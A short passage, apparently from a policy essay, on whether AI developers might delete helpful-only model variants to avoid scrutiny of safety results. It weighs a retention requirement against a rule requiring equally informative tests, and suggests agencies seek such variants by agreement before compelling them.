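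Signs of this would be system cards that stop mentioning helpful-only models, or sworn statements that list deletions soon after each round of testing. Neither proves bad faith, because deleting a dangerous model is also good security practice.

A legislature could require large developers to keep any helpful-only model used to produce a published safety result for a year, encrypted and offline. That would preserve the evidence, but the stored model would be a target for theft. A better rule would require developers to provide an equally informative test, by a method of their choice, whether or not such a model exists. A company would then gain nothing by deleting its helpful-only model, because it would have to make another or find a method that worked as well.

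Until a legislature acts, agencies should seek variants by agreement before compelling developers to provide them. Developers may voluntarily share fewer variants if each one they share becomes the target of a compulsory demand.
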